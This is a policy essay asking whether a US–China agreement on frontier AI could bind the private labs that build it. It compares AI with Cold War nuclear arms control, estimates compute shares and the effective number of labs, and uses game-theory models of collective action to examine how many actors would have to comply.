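# Could a US–China agreement on AI bind the private companies that build it?

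## Who owned the nuclear arsenals, and who owns frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with those close behind them. A developer, or lab, is an organisation that trains its own frontier models. Competing private companies in the United States and China build most of these models and sell the public access to them. Each government sees the other country as its main rival in the field. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have nonetheless talked about the technology's dangers in 2026, and people who hope for a firmer agreement often think of the nuclear arms control that Washington and Moscow worked out from the 1960s onwards as a precedent.

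Nuclear arms control is an incomplete precedent for an AI agreement because American and Soviet leaders bargained over weapons that their own governments owned and could decide to scrap. A US president who promised Xi a limit on frontier AI would be making a promise about companies that the government does not own. Xi would be in a similar position, though how similar is debatable. Could an agreement between the two governments bind those companies, and would binding them be enough if people elsewhere can build the same technology?

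A party is an actor that negotiates and signs an agreement; in a treaty, that is normally a state. A regulated actor doesn't sign but has to change its conduct for the agreement to work. A spoiler stays outside the agreement and could defeat its purpose by carrying on as before. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Those three states were the original parties, and the weapons laboratories, which had to move their tests underground, were regulated actors. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Their tests still produced fallout, but on too small a scale to defeat the treaty's purpose, so they were not spoilers.

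### Weapons that belonged to governments

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) puts the two arsenals at more than 60,000 weapons at their height; Britain, France and China had a few hundred each. A treaty between the two governments therefore covered almost all the weapons that mattered. Soviet negotiators complained about the British and French missiles but mostly signed treaties that left them out.

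Nuclear arsenals were also simpler to monitor, because each side had one rival to follow and many of the things it was looking for were large and in the open. Kissinger and Allison recall that, while both superpowers were still striving for superiority, they reached an informal understanding that neither would interfere with the other's surveillance of its territory. The agreements of 1972 and 1979 then limited missile launchers, which satellites can count, and the treaties of 1991 and 2010 reduced their number.

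All of this depended largely on the signatories' control of the weapons, which in the American case was established by statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion), along with nearly all the plants that produced it. The act barred anyone from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring an atomic weapon without the commission's authority. It also ruled out patents on inventions useful only for making such weapons. Even the armed forces could receive a bomb only when the president directed the commission to deliver one.

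American companies did much of the work of building the US arsenal, but they built only what the government ordered. General Electric made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, both in government-owned plants. Boeing built the Minuteman missile and Lockheed built the Polaris. A contractor could not decide on its own to make extra warheads, sell them or put them on alert. When Britain wanted Polaris in 1962, Harold Macmillan asked John F. Kennedy, rather than Lockheed, for the missiles.

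The Soviet Union had no private firms for an arms agreement to bind. From 1953 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran the nuclear weapons complex, including its closed cities. The diplomats who negotiated with Washington answered to the same party leadership as the engineers who built the warheads.

The contrast between state-owned arsenals and privately owned AI can be overstated. American contractors lobbied for their programmes, and Dwight Eisenhower warned against the influence of a "military-industrial complex" in his farewell address of January 1961. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own civilian reactors under a federal licence, although the government kept title to the fuel for another ten years. In 1988 Soviet inspectors took up posts outside a private company's missile plant in Utah.

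So control over decisions probably mattered more than legal title. Boeing's shareholders owned the company, but the US government decided how many missiles to order and whether to deploy them, and it had that power whoever owned the factory. Licensing gave it similar but weaker control over civilian reactors. For AI, then, it matters less who owns the shares than who makes the decisions an agreement would cover.

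### Models that belong to companies

Companies currently make most of those decisions. In 2023, Kissinger and Allison listed this first among the differences between nuclear technology and AI. They wrote that governments had led the development of nuclear technology, while in AI, scientists at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few smaller start-ups were far ahead of any comparable government effort. They described the companies as locked in a "gladiatorial struggle" with one another, and believed the companies were certain to give national interests too little weight when trading risk against reward.

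Given that, it is a little odd how closely Kissinger and Allison's remedy resembled the old one. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi to discuss AI arms control face to face because, they argued, only their two countries had the talent and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. Each president would tell the other how his country was making sure that its companies did not export risks. The two governments would make promises to each other, and each would then hold its own companies to them through domestic implementation, the laws and orders by which a state makes its international promises binding on companies and people. Kissinger and Allison were fairly hopeful about this step, and pointed to a joint safety pledge that seven American companies had made at the White House that July. But a company can withdraw a pledge, and a treaty partner would want to know what happens if one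 does.

Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser when Washington and Beijing first held official talks on AI risk. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) also observes that in the United States, at least, AI development is driven by the private sector, "and not by one company, but by many competing against ...". He concludes that talks on reducing the risks must involve a wider range of actors than arms control did, though he thinks there is no substitute for diplomacy between governments. He does not specify what role the companies would have in the talks. That role matters because a company consulted about a limit would be a regulated actor, in the terms used above, while a company asked to sign one would be a party.

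More recently, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the US president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, with the heads of frontier AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Each of these executives is a single person who decides to release models that could eventually lead to harm to millions of people. Gibbons notes that a launched missile kills within half an hour, whereas the harm from a model comes later, when people use it maliciously. In both cases, she worries that too much responsibility is concentrated in one person.

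Nixon could promise Leonid Brezhnev a ceiling on missile launchers because he commanded the people who would have had to exceed it. Trump has no such command over Altman and Amodei, who hold no public office. They answer to boards and investors, and their customers can switch to a competitor next month. If Trump promised China when they would release a model, he would be making a promise about a decision that belongs to them. He may well be able to keep it, but he would have to take further action at home, and the Chinese side would have to believe that he had done so.

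Releasing an AI model also has no good nuclear counterpart, because no contractor ever made a warhead available for anyone to copy. A company can keep a model on its own machines and sell access, which lets it change or withdraw the model later. It can instead publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, so that other people can run and alter the model on their own machines. Developers in both countries have released such "open-weight" models. A company that has published its weights cannot recall the copies, whatever agreement its government later signs.

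Kissinger and Allison's second difference was that AI is digital, whereas warheads were physical and could be counted. Sullivan similarly says that counting algorithms is very different from counting missiles. This seems right about models but less so about the hardware they run on. Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. These chips are physical objects that must be manufactured, shipped and powered. If an agreement needs something to count, chips are the most likely candidate. But private companies make the chips too, and some of those companies are neither American nor Chinese.

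A government that can forbid a company's sales has real power over it, and Washington decides by licence which American chips may go to China. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American designer Nvidia, was still the most advanced that China could buy (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But the American government has not taken over the decision about what to make and who may have it, as it did with plutonium in 1946.

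### What the two governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese diplomats and experts held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva in 2024. According to Sullivan, the session produced no significant results. That November, Biden and Xi jointly stated that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly anyone would disagree with it and it concerned weapons that both governments owned outright.

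Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December. The September summit produced the most on paper, with each government issuing its own account. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the two AI commitments in the American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The first is a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The second is "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not for a future machine.) She also quotes a Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting, according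 to which the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, and AI must stay under human control.

The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the incident channel and the November dialogue in a one-page statement, which the Associated Press found light on detail (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear what kind of incident would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

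That vagueness matters more for AI than it would for missiles. If a Soviet missile had gone off course, the Soviet military would have known. A serious AI incident could easily begin inside a company, and a government can report only what it has been told. As published, neither government's September commitments require developers to report anything to anyone. Lonergan notes that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification (checking that the other party is keeping the agreement) and would not restrain AI development on either side. She considers them confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that give rivals a clearer view of each other and so, perhaps, make them less likely to enter a crisis by accident. Her reading seems correct, though the channel could still be useful without limiting anyone.

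Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This came closer to the companies' own business, because developers do much of that testing. But an exchange of practices requires no one to adopt them, and according to the same report, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

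The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an unsigned item on a financial news site, reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes Trump's phrase as "joint guardrails" and adds that he gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Perhaps he meant both, since guardrails need not be regulations if they apply only to what governments themselves do, or if companies adopt them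 voluntarily.

China's official account is less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention guardrails, companies or military decisions.

The military point comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on it. His wording varied. In one sentence, humans were to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes; elsewhere in the interview, as AsiaOne quotes it, the rule covered only a "major military operation". The second rule is much narrower, since armed forces make thousands of small decisions for every major operation. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control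 of military SI*, found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Even if it works, it is still the part of the year's diplomacy that most resembles the nuclear case, because it is about the conduct of armed forces, and Xi and Trump can each give orders to their own. A company that sells a model to the Pentagon might have to build in a step where an officer approves the action, but the duty would fall on the Pentagon, and the company could go on training and selling whatever it liked to everyone else.

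Neither government has published anything from these meetings that places a duty on a developer. The White House collected promises from American companies within days of the September summit, but in a separate, voluntary accord that does not include China. The rule that did bind private firms that autumn, including some abroad, came from Washington alone. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The rule was meant to hold China back.

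## How many actors would have to comply?

The number of actors depends on what the agreement forbids. A limit on military use would fall mostly on the two countries' armed forces. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would work only if every developer able to train one complied, because one published copy can supply everyone else. The table lists the main companies that each of four kinds of rule would involve in late 2026.

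| Rule | Parties | Regulated actors | Likely spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on the largest training runs | United States, China | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI; the companies that rent them compute (Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave); Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese labs once they come near the cap | Few for now; later, perhaps, a state-backed project in a third country |
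| Testing before release | United States, China | The same labs, plus Amazon, Z.ai, Xiaomi and ByteDance | Mistral and other foreign developers, if their models come close to the frontier |
| A ban on publishing dangerous weights | United States, China; probably France and others before long | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia | Any capable developer elsewhere, such as Mistral; anyone who steals or leaks weights |
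| Limits on military use | United States, China | The two armed forces and their suppliers, such as Palantir, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Norinco in China | Russia and other military powers |

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. Xiaomi is better known for phones, and ByteDance for TikTok. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's lab, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it. Mistral is a French developer.

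A cap on the compute that a developer may use to train one model would mainly constrain American companies, since Chinese labs have far less compute. If negotiators set the cap just above the largest American training run so far, Chinese labs might not have to change anything for some time. Xi would find that easy to accept, but Trump would struggle to defend it at home. A lower cap would constrain more Chinese labs, but it would also require American companies to train smaller models than they already have.

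A testing rule covers more developers than a ban on publishing weights, but it can still work if some of them don't comply. If Mistral skipped the agreed tests, and its model was no more capable than others that had already passed, the lapse would probably do little harm. A ban on publishing weights would fail if even one developer broke it.

### Who has the computing power?

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the number and location of AI chips. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The American share is still rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news article about the same data, puts it at 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher, at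 about 18 per cent, when measured by the number of chips, because it relies more on weaker chips. Inspectors who counted chips would therefore find a larger Chinese share than inspectors who measured computing power.

Ownership is even more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. This estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the machines that Chinese firms rent abroad. It is also based on sales, whereas the 10 per cent figure comes largely from customs records, so the two need not agree. Dan Wang's *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026) gives the United States roughly seven times China's compute, which fits the 10 per cent figure better.

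That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world, nearly twice China's share. Some of it belongs to the big American cloud companies, which often build data centres abroad.

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. A government that wanted to cap training runs could therefore apply the rule to the lab, to the company it rents from, or to both.

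Inspecting only the largest AI data centres would not be enough, because most of the world's AI computing power is elsewhere. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that just over 60 of the largest sites, running or under construction in July 2026, account for roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of the largest 60 are in China.

### The effective number of actors

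A plain head count treats Google and a start-up as equals. Economists and political scientists often correct for this with an "effective number". They take each actor's share of the total, square it, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the result:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Suppose six labs hold 40, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5 per cent of the compute. Squaring each share as a fraction and adding the results gives 0.245, and 1 divided by 0.245 is about 4.1, so the compute is about as concentrated as it would be among four equal labs. With six equal labs the result would be 6, and if one lab had nearly all the compute it would be close to 1.

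Shares of computing power can be estimated for the five American labs that have the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each lab was using in December 2025 for research, training and running its models. It measures this in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Lab | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
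|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

The squares add up to 0.222, so the effective number is about 4.5. Epoch is quite unsure about some of these labs, but that has little effect on the effective number. If Google DeepMind had 2.5 million H100-equivalents, the top of Epoch's range, it would only fall to 4.1.

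The effective number of labs can't exceed five when the list has only five labs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, partly because Epoch knows that industry better, and acknowledges that the leading Chinese labs compete with less compute. A rough way to add them is to divide all the compute that Chinese companies own, about a million H100-equivalents, equally among five hypothetical Chinese labs. Expanding the list to ten labs raises the effective number by only one and a half, to about 6, because each added lab has so little compute.

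The five American labs probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest goes to uses such as picking posts for Instagram. But a company with enough of that compute could switch it to training a frontier model, which is one reason a cap would have to cover owners who have no such plan today.

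The same calculation for countries gives between 1.8 and 1.9, depending on how the 18 per cent of compute outside the United States and China is divided. A result near two is no reason for optimism about a two-government bargain, because the formula measures only how concentrated the compute is. If the United States had 72 per cent and 28 other countries had 1 per cent each, the result would still be about 1.9, but there would be no second power to sign with.

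The effective number also gives little weight to small actors that could undermine an agreement. An actor with 5 per cent of the total compute adds only 0.0025 to the sum of squares, but that share may be enough to train and publish a dangerous model. The effective number is therefore a fair guide for a cap on training runs, which limits compute. For a ban on publishing weights, it is better to count every developer who could break the ban.

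### How far behind is too far to matter?

That second count depends on how close to the frontier a developer has to be before its conduct matters. Two or three developers are at the very front. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index of model capability, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far below.

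The leading developers of open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The list of developers that would have to comply must therefore include Moonshot if it covers everyone within about three months of the frontier, and Amazon as well if it extends to six months.

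These lags vary considerably. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days of its lag have passed since then. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the followers are further behind than they appear.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. On another widely used index, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, October 2026). The gap is wider on cybersecurity. Barry found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch, October 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of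 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). An analysis of 17 benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models for questions they can see.

With a tolerance of six or seven months, the list probably has about ten developers on it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon are already there, and Z.ai and DeepSeek belong because of their results in the cybersecurity tests. Xiaomi and Meta probably do too, since *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists their models among the rivals that Kimi overtook in October. SpaceXAI has enough compute to compete. There are more developers further behind the frontier. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantive providers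 of closed models and says there are far more in the open-weight market.

All ten of those developers are American or Chinese, which supports the case for a two-government bargain. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, likewise finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch's database. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons because its development spans "tens of firms and countries", and that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two. But a model can count as "notable" just for being highly cited or historically interesting, and a cap on the largest training runs would not need most of these models' makers to comply. Klyman and Piliero themselves think that the United States and China have enough of the world's compute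 to decide what controls to place on advanced AI.

The lag also roughly indicates how long a limit would last if it left someone out. If the American labs stopped at today's level and Moonshot did not, Moonshot might catch up in about three months at its present pace. It might take longer, because followers learn partly from the models ahead of them and would have less to learn from. In either case, the US government would not keep a limit in place for long on its own.

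AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that if models just behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling a small set of companies would not prevent the uses that matter. The argument depends mostly on that condition. A criminal may well be content with a slightly older model, but a government racing to automate AI research would not be.

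### What happens as training gets cheaper?

A treaty needs a threshold that a company can tell it has crossed, and the usual proposal is an amount of training compute. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a chip. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

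By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above that line, from twelve developers. Seven of the developers were American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now Z.ai), and the other two were Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two of the models had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Raising the line tenfold would have cut the number of developers from twelve to two.

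DeepSeek was not among the twelve, although by Raschka's method its R1 model was only 130 days behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025. A rule limited to models above 10²⁵ FLOP would not have covered R1, the Chinese model that alarmed Washington most that year.

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Outsiders can't easily check the forecast, even though the first of those dates is weeks away. Epoch's May 2026 article on the labs' compute says that Epoch has limited data on the training of closed frontier models after early 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and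 that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than the year before. Epoch's middle scenario had assumed that releases would grow by 18 per cent a year, so the true figure may be towards the low end. An agreement with a compute threshold would first have to make companies disclose information about training that they now keep private.

Cheaper training and a growing supply of chips both push up the number of actors that would have to comply. Chips become roughly 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, which by itself halves the hardware cost of a given training run in a little over two and a half years, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a training run that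 uses a given share of the world's capacity today will use a tenth of that share in about two years, and an ordinary-sized company may be able to afford it.

The number of leading AI developers may be shrinking. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. In a simple case from Epoch AI's May article, the two start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the money could run out well before then. But Chinese rivals have less to spend. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch's *Leading AI companies*.

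The number of companies near the frontier could stay small while the number able to train a 2026-level model keeps growing. Negotiators could let the threshold rise with the frontier, which would keep the list of regulated companies short enough for two governments to manage. In Epoch's 2025 projection, only about 11 models a year would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run in 2030 (between 3 and 56 in its extreme scenarios), compared with 200 or more above 10²⁶ FLOP.

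A threshold that rises with the frontier covers the right companies if the danger comes from being ahead, as in a race for a decisive military advantage. But a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, is just as dangerous when the tenth company acquires it. Some abilities of this kind have already reached companies behind the frontier. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes that users had not yet received and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A rising threshold would eventually leave models like GLM-5.3 outside the agreement.

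## Why would more actors make a bargain harder?

Ten developers would obviously seem to find it harder to keep an agreement than two would, for several reasons. A government can deal with some of these more easily than others.

The economist Mancur Olson set out the best-known version of the argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It concerns goods that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped pay for them, such as a tariff that an industry has lobbied for. Each member would rather the others paid. In a small group, one member may gain enough that paying is worthwhile anyway. In a large group, each member's share of the benefit is small, and one missing contribution makes little difference. Olson concluded that rational people will not act in their common interest unless the group is quite small or there is "coercion or some other special device" (quoted by Elinor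 Ostrom).

More careful AI development would be a good of this kind. If every lab but one tested its models for longer, the one that didn't would still benefit from the added safety and would probably gain some customers.

Size can also be an advantage. Large groups have more money and more people who might contribute, and some studies find that they act together more readily than small ones. This advantage matters less for a limit on AI, because a limit requires labs to refrain from something, and the restraint of most labs can't make up for one that is careless.

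Lamberth and Scharre apply similar reasoning to weapons in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They argue that the feasibility of arms control depends partly on how many countries must agree, how clear the rule is, and whether states can comply and verify that others do. The US–Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but only two governments had to accept them. Even when a treaty was open to every country, the superpowers could settle the terms and make it easier for others to follow. Lamberth and Scharre expect AI to be harder because it is so widespread that "numerous actors would need to agree". They were writing about military uses, though, and counting countries. A cap on the largest training runs would need agreement from far fewer actors.

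### From two players to many

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, asks why states sometimes keep promises that no higher authority can enforce. The number of actors is only part of the answer. An agreement is possible only if each side prefers it to having none. When either side does not, Oye calls the situation Deadlock. If Trump and Xi would both rather race than accept a limit, there will be no agreement, however many companies there are.

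Two actors that would both prefer a limit may still be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing while the other holds back and worst by holding back alone. They can often escape it if they expect to keep dealing with each other, because each can answer a breach with one of its own. Escaping it becomes harder as more actors join.

A larger group is more likely to include someone who can't be relied on, such as a government that cares little about the future or is too weak at home to do what it promised. If each actor independently has a 5 per cent chance of being unreliable, the chance that at least one of them is unreliable is about 10 per cent with two actors and 46 per cent with twelve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a related danger, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everybody.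 It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do), several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 can have been close to the frontier.

Breaches also become harder to recognise. Oye notes that Washington and Moscow disagreed about what counted as breaking the terms of détente, even though each had only one rival to watch. Accidents can also look like cheating. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed. Each additional lab in an agreement could cause a similar accident.

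Punishing a party that breaks the bargain may be the worst problem. When there are only two parties, one can retaliate against the other without hurting anyone else. Oye imagines twenty prisoners instead of two, any one of whom can convict all the others by confessing. If one does, the rest can retaliate only by confessing next time, which harms the loyal prisoners along with the traitor. If labs agreed to pause training and one of them resumed, the others would face much the same choice. They could resume too, which would end the pause, or tolerate the violation.

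More actors also have more interests to reconcile before anyone signs. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to find a way out, with the crisis of 1914, when it was much harder even to identify which actors mattered and what they wanted.

None of this establishes a number of players at which cooperation fails. Some standard results in game theory, the "folk theorems", show that any number of players can cooperate if they are patient enough. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds a limit by adding the condition that, after a breach, the remaining parties must want to carry out the punishment rather than agree to overlook the offence.

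In the simplest version of Barrett's model, restraint costs a country *c* and gives every country, itself included, a benefit *d*. Suppose one of N countries leaves. If the others carry on, each receives (N − 1)d − c. If they all give up, each receives nothing. Their threat to give up is believable only if carrying on would be no better, which means that

N ≤ 1 + c/d

If a country gives up 5 by restraining itself and the benefit is 1, an agreement can hold among at most six countries. If the benefit rises to 4, the limit falls to two, because any two countries would want to continue after a third had left, and the third would know it. Barrett finds that three countries can be too many for some problems and 200 a "small" number for others, but very large groups hold together only when they have little to gain. This is a problem for AI because the more dangerous a race looks, the more the careful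 parties will want to keep restraining themselves after someone defects, and the less the defector has to fear from them.

### A prize shared among n labs

Economists use a simple model of price-fixing to show that the temptation to defect grows with the number of firms. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission's competition department, sets out the model. The same arithmetic applies when the public would like firms to hold back.

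Suppose n identical labs all respect a limit on training. They avoid an expensive race and split a prize, P, equally in each period. A lab that breaks the limit takes the whole prize for one period. Its rivals then abandon the limit too, and competition reduces every lab's profit to zero from then on.

The discount factor, δ, measures how much a lab cares about the future: a dollar in the next period is worth δ dollars now. Keeping to the limit for ever is worth

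(P/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = P / (n(1 − δ))

while breaking it is worth P. Restraint therefore lasts only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

That is 0.50 for two labs, 0.83 for six and 0.92 for twelve. As the group grows, each lab has a smaller share to lose by cheating and more to take from the others.

Ivaldi and colleagues don't include a fine, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a government is certain to fine any lab that breaks the limit, and does so at once. If the fine is a fraction *f* of the prize, breaking the limit is worth only (1 − f)P, and the condition becomes

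δ ≥ 1 − 1/(n(1 − f))

A fine of f = 1 − 2/n brings the threshold back to 0.50, its level with only two labs. A fine of 1 − 1/n lowers it to zero, so even a lab that gave no weight to the future would comply.

| Labs | Threshold with no fine | Highest return per period at which restraint lasts | Fine that restores the two-lab threshold | Fine that needs no patience at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | None | 1/2 of the prize |
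| 6 | 0.83 | 20% | 2/3 of the prize | 5/6 of the prize |
| 12 | 0.92 | 9% | 5/6 of the prize | 11/12 of the prize |

The third column gives the threshold as a rate of return. Six labs will hold back if they could earn no more than 20 per cent a period by investing elsewhere. If a period is a year, most companies would meet that condition. But the fines are large. For six labs, the fine is two thirds of the prize, which is four times what each lab earns in a period by complying. If the government caught only half of the offenders, it would have to double the fine.

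This is an illustration, not evidence. It assumes that the labs are identical, that the prize never changes, that everyone sees a breach immediately and that no new lab can enter. It also leaves out safety. Studies of real cartels have produced conflicting results on whether having fewer firms makes a cartel more likely.

More realistic assumptions mostly make restraint harder. If the labs' shares are unequal, the smallest lab has the most to gain from cheating, and its threshold is 1 minus its share, or 0.95 for a lab with 5 per cent. Slow detection also raises the threshold. If a lab that cheats can take the whole prize for three periods before its rival responds, the threshold for two labs rises to 0.79, almost the same as for five labs that respond at once.

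For frontier AI, the most worrying change is the possibility of a breakthrough. Ivaldi and colleagues consider an innovation that lets an outsider wipe out the existing firms, which makes future profits less certain and so less worth protecting. If their calculation is extended to n labs, even perfectly patient labs hold back only if the chance of such a breakthrough in each period is no more than 1/n, which is one in two for two labs but one in six for six. So even a lab with patient investors may rush because it doubts there will be later profits to share.

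### When a company stops counting as a player

A large enough fine makes the governments, rather than the labs, the players in the bargain. If a lab will lose money by breaking the limit whatever its rivals do, its patience and the number of other labs no longer affect whether it complies. This is the exception Olson makes for coercion. Barrett similarly distinguishes firms, which can write a contract and have a court enforce it if they are legally allowed to cooperate, from states, which have to rely on their own threats.

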